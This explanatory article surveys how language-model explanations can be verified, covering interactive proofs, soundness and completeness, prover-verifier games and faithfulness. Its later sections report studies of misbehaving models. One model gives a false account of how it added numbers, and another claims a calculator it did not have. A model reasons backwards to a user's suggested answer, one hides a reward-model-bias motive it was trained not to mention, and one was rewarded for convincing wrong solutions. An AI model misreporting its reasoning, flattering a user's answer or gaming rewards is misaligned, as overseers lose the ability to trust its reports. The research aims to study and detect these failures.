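# Verifiability of language-model explanations: soundness, completeness and the difference from transparency

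## What is a checkable explanation?

A language model is a computer program that writes text a fragment at a time. Its developers train it on very large collections of text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Given a hard question, a current model usually writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. It may also give an explanation, which here means any text the model gives in support of its answer, such as a derivation, a proof, an argument or a set of sources. Sometimes the chain of thought is also the explanation.

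A reader who receives an answer and an explanation from a large language model (LLM) has to decide whether to accept the answer. If she could have worked it out herself, the explanation only saves her time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) starts from the harder case, in which she could not. LLMs increasingly give people arguments they could not have produced themselves, such as derivations with many steps or audits of long schedules, and reading such an argument is not enough to establish whether its conclusion is true.

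An explanation can look right and still be wrong, as a school problem in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? In the correct solution, Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45. In another, written by a model that the researchers had rewarded for being convincing and wrong, Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15, so her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Every multiplication in the second solution is correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will accept it. To find the error, the reader has to compare each line with the question, which uses "five times" for the father's age, not Shawna's.

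The research behind that example, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), calls an explanation legible if a person, or another system that people trust, can understand it so fully that they would spot any possible error. It compares legible explanations to the written opinions of courts, which give the reasons for a ruling so that the public can have grounds to trust it. The comparison is apt in that people don't take a judge's opinion as a record of everything the judge thought. It is less apt in that courts publish opinions with mistakes in them. Spotting any possible error is a very high bar, and the paper's experiments use a weaker standard.

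Under this definition, whether an explanation is checkable depends on who or what is checking it, as well as on the text. A proof that a number theorist can check line by line may be incomprehensible to other readers. Anyone who claims that a model's explanations are checkable therefore needs to specify the checker.

### Provers and verifiers

Computer scientists had a theory of this situation decades before language models existed. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) described a prover, who supplies a claim and the evidence for it, and a verifier, who examines the evidence and accepts or rejects. They required that any procedure for proving theorems make it possible to prove a true theorem, impossible to prove a false one, and easy to check a proof, however long the prover needed to find it.

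The first requirement, now called completeness, is that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a right answer. The second, soundness, is that the verifier does not accept a wrong answer, however the prover argues for it. Both usually allow a small, stated probability of failure. Accepting a wrong answer is called a false acceptance and is a failure of soundness, while rejecting a right answer is called a false rejection and is a failure of completeness.

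The standard theory before 1985 dealt with proofs that can be "written down in a book". In their 1985 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to cover proofs that can be "explained in class", where students interrupt at the doubtful points. A proof in a book is harder to write, because the text must answer every question in advance. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, adds the example of a courtroom, where a witness whose story withstands hostile cross-examination has proved something by legal standards. The 1985 paper also let the verifier choose its questions at random by tossing coins. László Babai independently devised a similar scheme, the Arthur–Merlin game, in which the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, explain that Merlin is the prover, whose unlimited computing power resembles magic, and King Arthur is the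 verifier, who has to check Merlin's claims by ordinary means.

The theory of interactive proofs assumes that the verifier does not trust the prover, because, as Goldreich writes, "If the verifier trusts the prover then no proof is needed." Soundness must hold against every strategy a prover could follow, including that of a liar with infinite computing power. A verifier with this guarantee need not know who or what the prover is. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff write in the 1989 journal version of their paper that it is enough for the verifier "to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses". A more powerful prover therefore does not weaken soundness, and it helps completeness because it can find evidence that a weaker one would miss.

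The verifier is weak because if it could find the answer alone, it would not need a prover. It must still perform its limited checks correctly, because the whole guarantee depends on them. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) applies the same division of labour to neural networks, such as language models, by pairing a limited but trusted verifier with a more capable but untrusted prover.

The classical theory fits language models well but imperfectly. No real model has unlimited computing power, so a guarantee that a prover with such power could prove every right answer is of little use to a user. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on AI safety, therefore works with "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which the honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computation and the verifier needs much less, while soundness still holds against provers with unlimited power. The classical theory also assumes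 that the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. People get tired and misread things, so Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes in the checking.

### Repeating a check

A verifier that makes random choices can sometimes be fooled by luck, but repeating the test makes this less likely. Arora and Barak give an example in which Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi by taste. While her back is turned, Arthur pours one into each of two unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left. Marla tastes both and names them. If she can't tell them apart, she will still be right half the time, so one success proves little. If they repeat the test 50 times, a guesser gets all 50 right with probability 1/2⁵⁰, which is less than one in a thousand trillion.

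If a false claim passes one check with probability at most 1/2, it passes k independent checks with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. Ten checks bring this probability below one in a thousand, and twenty bring it below one in a million. The checks are independent if nothing in the earlier ones improves the prover's chances in the next.

The example in the 1985 paper works the same way, with numbers in place of cups. Here a number counts as a square if it is the remainder left when some perfect square is divided by a fixed number m. For m = 7, leaving out zero, the squares are 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square. The verifier privately picks a number, say 5, and tosses a coin. On heads it sends the remainder of 5², which is 4. On tails it sends the remainder of 3 × 5², which is 5. The prover must say how the coin fell. Because 3 is not a square, heads always gives a square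 and tails never does, so a prover that can tell squares from non-squares is right every time. If the prover had made the same claim about 2, which is a square, heads and tails would both give 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, and the prover could only guess. With m = 7 the verifier could check the claim alone by listing the squares, but for very large m, Goldwasser and colleagues knew of no fast way to recognise squares without the factors of m.

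All this depends on Marla not knowing how the coin landed. If she can see the cups being filled, her 50 successes are worthless. Checks that share a weakness also aren't independent, so ten readers with the same blind spot give about as much protection as one.

The value of random checking also depends on how likely each check is to catch an error. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who tests a conference schedule by picking one requirement at random, such as a speaker's free hours or the size of a room, and comparing it with fixed records. If there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks one, a single check misses the conflict with probability 199/200, and it takes 919 independent random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 1 percent. The organiser would do better to go through the whole list once. Random checking works well when a false claim must contain errors in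 many places, or when every round tests the whole claim, as with the cups.

Zhang and colleagues point out that each further check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If Marla has a real but imperfect palate and is right 95 percent of the time, she will get through all 50 rounds only about 8 percent of the time, so Arthur will usually reject her true claim. If he instead requires at least 40 correct answers out of 50, Marla will almost always pass, while a guesser will pass about once in 84,000 attempts. Goldwasser and colleagues (1989) recommend a rule of this kind, a majority vote over many runs, for proofs in which an honest prover can also fail.

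### The factors of 8051

Some explanations can be checked without randomness or interaction. A certificate is evidence that a fixed procedure can check quickly. The standard example is the factors of a number, which can be hard to find. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest around 1960 that gave him five minutes to factor 8051. He missed the problem because he spent too long looking for a clever method that he was sure existed.

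Suppose a language model outputs the claim that 8051 is not prime, with the explanation "83 × 97". The verifier confirms that both factors are whole numbers greater than 1, multiplies them to get 8300 − 249 = 8051, and accepts the explanation.

This check is sound because a prime number, by definition, is not the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. No prover, however capable, can write down a pair that makes the verifier accept a prime as not prime, so the probability of error is zero. The first step is necessary because without it, "1 × 8053" would persuade the verifier that the prime number 8053 is not prime. The check is complete because every whole number above 1 that is not prime does have such a pair, and a prover that has found one need only state it. Completeness does not guarantee that a particular prover will find a pair, and the young Pomerance, though honest, had no pair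 to submit.

The explanation doesn't show how the prover found the factors. The prover could have divided 8051 by one number after another up to its square root, which is just under 90. It could have noticed that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). It could have used a method that John Pollard invented in 1975, which runs through a sequence of random-looking numbers and reaches 97 in three steps. It could also have looked the factors up or guessed. In every case it writes the same "83 × 97", and the verifier does the same multiplication. The check would work just as well if the model added a false story about how it found the factors. Pomerance notes that because anyone can test a proposed factor, mathematicians can use factoring methods that nobody has proved to work in general.

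Suppose a model instead claims that 8053 is prime and explains, "I looked for factors and found none." The claim is true, but a model could in good faith give the same explanation for 8051, which is 83 × 97, if it had stopped looking at 80. The verifier cannot examine the model's search, so it has no way to tell the two cases apart from the explanation. If it accepts the explanation, it will accept it for both numbers and is unsound, and if it rejects the explanation, it turns away a true claim.

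The verifier could settle the matter by repeating the search, dividing 8053 by each of the 24 primes below 90, but then the explanation would have contributed nothing. For a number with several hundred digits, the search would take too long to finish. The problem is with this explanation rather than the claim, since mathematicians have fast primality tests that don't search for factors.

The same asymmetry appears in problems that don't involve prime numbers. Goldreich (2025), in a popular account also called *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, asks whether there are non-negative whole numbers with x + y + z = 2, x − y ≥ 0, 2y + z ≤ 2 and z ≤ 1. Anyone can check by substitution that x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 is a solution. If there were no solution, no single set of values could show that. A claim that something exists can usually be certified by presenting the thing itself, but a claim that nothing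 of the kind exists needs a cleverer proof, which may require interaction. Complexity theory studies which claims such proofs can establish.

### Two useless verifiers

A verifier that accepts everything is perfectly complete, because it never rejects a correct answer. But it will also accept the false claim that 8053 is not prime, with any explanation or none. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound, since it never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects even the factorization 83 × 97 as proof that 8051 is not prime. Neither verifier's verdict depends on what the prover writes, so it gives no information about whether the answer is correct.

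A checker could plausibly accept every answer or reject every answer. A user who believes whatever the model writes accepts every answer, so if the model is right 95 percent of the time, the user's verdicts are also 95 percent accurate, even though the user never catches a mistake. A very cautious reviewer might reject every answer, and would get a perfect score on a test that counts only wrong answers accepted.

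## How are soundness and completeness defined for language models?

In the classical theory, a prover with unlimited computing power can always find the right answer and only has to convince the verifier. A language model may fail to find the right answer. Researchers who apply soundness and completeness to language models therefore have to decide whether an honest model's wrong answer counts against completeness. They also have to decide which dishonest provers the verifier must withstand.

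Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, define the classical conditions of completeness and soundness with explicit error terms. Completeness means that, with some prover, the verifier rejects each true claim with probability at most ε_c. Soundness means that, with every prover, the verifier accepts each false claim with probability at most ε_s. They require both errors to be at most 1/3, while *Neural Interactive Proofs* requires only that ε_c + ε_s be less than 1. This weaker condition still excludes every verifier that ignores both the claim and the prover and accepts with probability p, because its errors, ε_c = 1 − p and ε_s = p, add up to 1.

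Definitions meant for language models refer to a specific prover, because knowing that some prover could succeed is little help to the user of a particular model. For example, Shu and colleagues built Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 tasks in which a model must convince a program of a true claim. The completeness error is at most one in ten billion, so a capable enough prover would almost never fail, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 62 tasks over three runs.

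### The 2024 definition

Kirchner and colleagues write x for a problem, y(x) for its one right answer, and z for a solution, which is a text that ends in a final answer. The function correct(x, z) is 1 if that final answer equals y(x) and 0 if it does not. A prover π writes the solution π(x), and a verifier v gives each solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. A prover π from a family of models H is checkable by v if two conditions hold, where ∀ means "for every":

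- **Completeness:** ∀x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** ∀π′ in H, ∀x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem and the verifier to give each solution full marks. Soundness requires the verifier to give zero to every wrong solution that any prover in the family might write for any problem. The family includes provers trained to deceive.

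In the classical theory, soundness must hold against every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues require it to hold only against one family of models, because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a given size, architecture and training method. The family therefore only needs to cover the kind of model that people will actually ask. A verifier that is sound against every model in today's family could still accept a wrong solution from a more capable model next year.

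How much this weakens soundness depends on what H contains. To prove a theorem connecting their definition to a training game, Kirchner and colleagues let H contain every function from problems to solutions. Every wrong solution is then the output of some function in H, so the verifier has to reject every possible wrong solution. If H is a real family of models, the verifier only has to reject the wrong solutions those models would produce.

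Neural networks can't be expected to meet either condition perfectly, so the experiments use relaxed versions. Kirchner and colleagues replace completeness with a high pass rate (the share of problems that the helpful prover gets right) and high recall (the share of its right solutions that the verifier accepts). They replace soundness with a low rate of accepting wrong solutions from attackers with limited training. They compare verifiers by how long various attackers must train before they succeed. They call these attacks "far from complete". A verifier that resists them might still be fooled by a different attacker, or by the same one with more training.

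### Separating correctness from checkability

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, keep the same notation but make correctness a condition of its own: ∀x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1. Checkability then consists of the other two conditions:

- **Completeness:** ∀x, if correct(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** ∀x, ∀z′, if correct(x, z′) = 0, then v(x, z′) = 0.

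Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the prover's answers when they are correct. Soundness again covers every possible solution text z′, whoever or whatever wrote it, as in the classical standard.

Kim and Lee consider it unnatural to make correctness part of checkability, because a model can realistically get some problems wrong while giving correct, checkable proofs for others. Their own system also requires separating the two, because one model, the solver, chooses the answer, and another, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check. The translator is supposed to keep the solver's answer, which Kim and Lee call faithfulness, although that word more often describes whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its answer. Under the 2024 definition, even a perfect translator would fail completeness whenever the solver was wrong.

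A drawback of this separation is that a model can satisfy Kim and Lee's completeness by getting every problem wrong, because the verifier then has no right answers to reject. Their completeness therefore means little unless the model's accuracy is also reported.

### An example with 100 problems

Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 80 right. A verifier judges the explanations. An adversary then rewrites the explanations for the 20 wrong answers, without changing the answers, and the verifier judges the new explanations.

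| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 72 | 8 |
| 20 wrong answers, model's own explanations | 3 | 17 |
| Same 20 wrong answers, adversary's explanations | 9 | 11 |

This verifier is neither complete nor sound under either strict definition, because a single mistake of the relevant kind violates each condition. The relaxed definitions replace these conditions with rates. Completeness in the 2024 sense is the share of all problems on which the model is right and the verifier accepts, here 72 of 100, or 72 percent. Completeness in Kim and Lee's sense is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, here 72 of 80, or 90 percent. The first rate equals the second multiplied by the model's accuracy, which is 80 percent.

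The 72 percent measures how often a user will get a right answer that also passes the check. A developer deciding whether to improve the model or its explanations needs the 80 and 90 percent separately. Completeness in Kim and Lee's sense is also easier to inflate. If the model gave wrong answers to the eight problems where the verifier had rejected its right ones, this measure would rise from 90 to 100 percent (72 of 72), although the model had become worse. Completeness in the 2024 sense would stay at 72 percent.

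The false acceptance rate is 3 of 20 (15 percent) with the model's own explanations and 9 of 20 (45 percent) with the adversary's. The 45 percent is a lower limit on what an adversary could achieve, because a more skilful one might get more than nine past the verifier.

With the model's own explanations, the verifier accepts 75 answers, of which 72 (96 percent) are right. This accuracy is weak evidence of soundness because it is high mostly due to the model getting most problems right. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, checked a weaker model that got only 20 of 100 problems right, it would accept 18 of the 20 right answers and 12 of the 80 wrong ones, so only 60 percent of the answers it accepted would be right.

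### Average and worst-case guarantees

The 96 percent is an average over the answers that the verifier accepted. Zhang and colleagues compare their work with selective prediction, in which a system answers some questions and abstains on others. Such methods can guarantee a limit on the average error rate among the answered questions, provided that new questions come from the same distribution as the labelled examples used to set the limit. Zhang and colleagues instead bound the probability of accepting each false claim, whatever the prover does. They call a review (δ, γ)-certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ.

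The difference between average and worst-case error matters when errors cluster on a few problems. Suppose that no prover can fool the verifier on 99 of 100 problems, but a certain false argument always fools it on the last one. The average false acceptance rate is at most 1 percent, but anyone who asks about the last problem has no protection, and repeating the check doesn't help because it fails every time. *Neural Interactive Proofs* makes the same distinction for a verifier that checks computer code. Training for low average error aims for a verifier that is usually right about new code, even if a prover can fool it with some incorrect programs, while training for low worst-case error aims for one that no program is likely to fool.

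An average also stops being valid once the prover reacts to the verdicts. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns which step the verifier rejected, replaces it and tries again until the verifier accepts the explanation. If each attempt to defend a wrong answer had an independent 15 percent chance of acceptance, as in the example above, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 80 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the success rate could be higher or lower. The rewritten explanations may also be unlike any in the data used to measure the 15 percent rate.

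Balcan and colleagues define a "trustable" verifier as one that, on most problems, rejects every faulty explanation, including ones unlike its training data. On those problems, retrying with new explanations does not weaken the guarantee. They also calculate how many training problems are needed to pick such a verifier from N candidates, assuming that one candidate is perfect. If each problem has only a few correct explanations and the training data include all of them, (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)) problems are enough, where ε is the share of problems on which the verifier may fail and δ is the chance that training fails to produce such a verifier. With a million candidates and both values at 1 percent, that is about 1,840 problems, the same number their formula gives for a verifier that only has a low average error. If problems have many correct explanations and the data show just one for each,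 the number needed grows in proportion to N instead of its logarithm.

Some researchers require a worst-case guarantee for soundness but only an average for completeness. Zhang and colleagues give the example of self-proving models, which are trained to convince a fixed verifier. Soundness must hold against every prover, but completeness is averaged over problems. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, give a reason for treating the two differently. If the verifier accepts a wrong step, the system may build further reasoning on it, but if the verifier rejects a correct step, the system can often ask for another. However, perfect soundness can cause many more false rejections. In some of their examples, allowing one more false acceptance removes arbitrarily many false rejections.

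### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Both definitions judge a solution only by its final answer. A solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes therefore counts as correct, even though the method is invalid. If the prover writes this solution, completeness requires the verifier to accept it, and a verifier that rejects it because of the invalid step makes a false rejection. Kirchner and colleagues' human checkers used a different standard because they were instructed to judge the solution and not just the final answer.

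Right answers with flawed reasoning are common in the models researchers have examined. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers read the reasoning behind 117 right answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems and found it sound in 49.6 percent of them. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of right answers from three small models, depending on the model. The models in these studies were small or dated from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

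One cause is that a model may be able to produce the answer before it writes any reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies solutions that reach the right answer without support from the preceding lines. When models had to answer these problems without reasoning, the right answer was among their top guesses 83 percent of the time. The paper attributes much of this to answers memorised in training.

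Faulty reasoning behind a right answer matters to someone who wants to learn the method or apply the argument to another case, but not to someone who needs only the answer. The 2025 paper by Balcan and colleagues offers a stricter standard, in which an explanation is correct only if every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. The crossed-out sixes fail this test. A mathematical proof must also reach its conclusion, but the paper's basic definition does not require the steps to reach an answer, so a series of valid but irrelevant steps would pass.

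### The choice of verifier

Kim and Lee call a prover checkable if there is a verifier for which completeness and soundness hold. Taken literally, this makes every prover checkable, because the verifier could solve each problem itself, compare its answer with the prover's and ignore the explanation. It would accept all right answers and reject all wrong ones, even if the explanations were gibberish. The definition only rules out some provers if the verifier is too weak to do this, which is the case Kim and Lee have in mind, since they want less capable systems to do the checking. *Neural Interactive Proofs* makes this limit explicit by requiring that the verifier do much worse when the provers send random messages than it could with good ones.

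Error rates vary among verifiers that do need the explanation. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares language models as checkers by their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on correct and on flawed proofs. Balanced accuracy ranges from 76.6 percent for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Smaller open models accept flawed proofs more often, which the paper counts as false negatives because it treats finding a flaw as the positive result. One prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 percent and made models in general more likely to reject correct proofs. A claim that a language model can check an explanation should therefore specify both the model and the prompt.

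Nobody can prove a bound on the errors of most such verifiers. If a false claim survives each round of questioning with probability at most q < 1, it survives T rounds with probability at most qᵀ. *Trust but Verify* (2026) starts from this bound but does not claim it for language models, because a model working near the limit of its knowledge may miss a flawed argument or reject a good one. It examines only whether the answers the verifier accepts are right more often than those it rejects.

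### Other meanings of "sound" and "complete"

In logic, a system of deduction is sound if everything provable in it is true, and complete if everything true is provable in it. Balcan and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing these properties with the soundness and completeness of a verifier. The logical properties concern which proofs exist under a fixed set of rules. They involve no probabilities and do not depend on whether a particular prover can find a proof or a particular reader can follow it.

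In research on explaining AI systems, soundness and completeness usually describe how well an explanation matches what it explains. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, use a neural network to put machine-checkable certificates into plain English. They define soundness as the share of the facts recovered from the explanation that are in the certificate, and completeness as the share of the certificate's facts that appear in the explanation. If a certificate contains ten facts and an explanation gives five, four of them from the certificate, its soundness is 80 percent and its completeness is 40 percent. They treat soundness as a strict requirement and completeness as an editorial choice, because a list of every fact can be harder to read.

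Other authors apply these terms to descriptions of the model itself. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call an explanation complete if it describes which variables and values a model used, in enough detail to show what the model is doing. They define verification separately, as experts testing a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

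*Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Jia, Saowakon and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation sound if it accurately describes how a system makes a prediction. In the paper's example, one model reads a patient's records and reports a few findings, such as abdominal pain, and another calculates the risk of pancreatic cancer from those findings. The findings are a sound explanation of the risk score because the second model uses nothing else. The explanation is still sound if the first model misread the records and the patient never had abdominal pain.

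## How does checking an explanation differ from seeing how the model computed?

A checkable explanation, such as the factors of 8051, need not describe how the model arrived at its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes it as whether an explanation is consistent with the model's decision process. Transparency is access to, and understanding of, the internal computation. There could be faithfulness without transparency if a model described its own process accurately to a reader who couldn't confirm the description. Transparency also requires more than access, since anyone can download an open model and look at the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but hardly anyone could explain what a given one does.

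### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how they influenced one another. They tested many of their findings by suppressing features and watching how the output changed.

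They found that the model ran two calculations in parallel to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorised fact about adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which was the model's answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). But when they traced the computation behind the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

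The model's reply is an excellent check on the answer, because carrying works for any two whole numbers and a child can follow each step. But it is a false report of what the model did. A faithful reply, "the sum is near 92 and ends in 5", would have been a worse check. It singles out 95 only if the estimate is off by less than 7, and the reader has no reason to believe that it is.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the way models learn. A model learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, where people carry the one. It learns to do sums separately, as training adjusts its internals until it produces the right numbers, and nothing forces the explanation to match the method. The researchers can't tell from their study how often the two differ, because they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they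 saw only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### The four combinations

An explanation can be checkable, faithful, both or neither. The same study includes one that is both. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find √0.64, the researchers could see that it used the square root of 64, and they classed its chain of thought as faithful. A reader can check the result by squaring 0.8.

Researchers gave a language model a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one. The model's explanation is unfaithful, and it gives a reader without a calculator nothing to check.

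The remaining combination is a faithful explanation that nobody can check. One example is the earlier claim that 8053 is prime because the model looked for factors and found none, provided it did look.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | √0.64 = 0.8, by way of √64 = 8 | 36 + 59 = 95, by carrying the 1 |
| **Not checkable** | 8053 is prime, after a real search for factors | The cosine of 23423, from a calculator that did not exist |

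In another version of the cosine problem, the user said he had worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, and Lindsey and colleagues saw it work backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine beginning with 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought ended at the new one. When the problem used √0.64 instead of the cosine, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

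A verifier can reject the result without knowing about this backwards reasoning. A calculator gives about 0.755 if 23423 is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees, so the step is wrong either way. If the suggested answer had been right, the check would have passed without showing the reader where the number came from.

Kirchner and colleagues call explainability and legibility complementary. They define explainability as giving an account, however complex, of the model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is correct. Legibility lets a reader verify a solution while ignoring how the model reasoned. They argue that either can exist without the other, and that correctness matters more than understanding, especially when the stakes are high. This ranking makes sense for problems like theirs, which come from school mathematics and have one right answer. It is harder to defend for decisions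 where several answers are acceptable and the reason for choosing one matters.

### What happens when training rewards only the answer

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers. A program compares each answer with a known solution, and the chain of thought itself is not rewarded. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training makes a model's answers depend more on its reasoning, and whether it makes the reasoning easier for others to follow.

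Their measure of dependence is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Take a question q, a chain of thought of T tokens (the fragments in which a model writes) and the model's answer y. The researchers cut the chain after k tokens, force the model to answer at once and record p_k, the probability that it gives to y. With the whole chain this probability is p_T. Then

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(Bernoulli(p_k) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T)), summed over k = 1, …, T.

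Bernoulli(p) is the distribution of a coin that lands heads with probability p. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they have no possible outcome in common. Suppose a model gives y a probability of 0 after each of the first 60 tokens of a 100-token chain, and a probability of 1 after each of the other 40. Its CIR is 0.6. If it gives y a probability of 1 from the start and throughout the chain, its CIR is 0, and the chain made no difference to the answer.

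The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns whether the chain leads to one answer without help from the question. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain t, which leaves t′. They then tell a separate model to follow t′ to an answer, once with the question in view and once without it. If ŷ is the answer that this second model gives,

SR(q, t) = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise.

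The SR of a task is the average over its questions.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that programs can grade. They chose tasks on which the model had some success but room to improve, and gave it 20,000 examples of each. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the separate verifier.

Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer on those tasks was more or less fixed before it began to reason. In a task about rearranging tables of numbers, accuracy could rise while the chain of thought shrank to a vague plan. In an extreme case, another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, was trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki. By the end of training, its reasoning consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from its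 instructions.

The researchers suspected that the models could learn many of these tasks without reasoning, so they trained more copies to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the copies that reasoned were on average 5 percentage points less accurate than those that answered directly. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. The reward had improved the answers on the first group of tasks even though the chain of thought did not need to contribute.

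Final-answer training doesn't always have this effect. Both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, where accuracy went from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This is probably because a model has to reason to solve these problems, so rewarding the answer also favours useful reasoning. The study's models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, which may behave differently.

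One of the two remedies Yu and colleagues found was to train the model on a few good examples before the reward training. They took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out clear solutions. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. With 64 such examples followed by the usual reward training, SR ended at about 0.65 and CIR at about 0.4, compared with below 0.1 and near 0.05 without the examples. Accuracy also improved, from about 30 percent without examples to between 50 and 63 percent with the larger sets of examples.

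The other remedy, which needs no examples, adds SR or CIR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. The extra reward did not help the model solve tasks that it almost always failed at the start, because the reward carries no information about how to do them.

Yu and colleagues call SR a permissive measure. A low score is good evidence that a chain is vague, but a high score doesn't show that every step is present, because the second model can fill gaps by itself. A high score also doesn't show that the steps are correct. A model that follows the false solution about Shawna's father will get 75 with or without the question, so that solution scores 1. Finding the error requires comparing the solution with the question, but SR gives high scores to chains that make the question unnecessary. SR therefore measures how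 clearly a chain leads to an answer and provides little evidence about soundness.

Rewarding SR also gives the model an incentive to copy the question into its chain, because the second model could then solve the problem itself. Yu and colleagues guarded against this with a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. The gains from the extra rewards remained, so copying does not account for all of them.

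### What each property is good for

Someone who needs the factors of 8051 doesn't need to know how the model found them, but the conference organiser has reason to care how the model chose a schedule. Many schedules may satisfy all 200 requirements, and checking the requirements shows that the model's schedule is one of these. It doesn't show why the model gave the best slot to one speaker and not another. If the model favoured speakers with English names, the schedule would still pass every check.

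Lindsey and colleagues studied a model known to have such a motive. Other researchers had trained it to satisfy the known biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and had penalised it for mentioning those biases. Asked for the top law schools in the United States, it gave a sensible list and added a reminder to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with that reply, but Lindsey and colleagues found that features representing reward-model biases were active in it. In samples of 50 replies, suppressing these features reduced the share that mentioned 9-1-1 from 42 to 6 percent. It also reduced the share that urged the user to vote, another of the biases, from 56 percent to zero.

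Knowing how a model works can also help predict what it will do on other inputs. A reader who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying digits would expect it to add 20-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones, given enough care. That expectation isn't justified if the model instead combines a rough estimate with the last digit.

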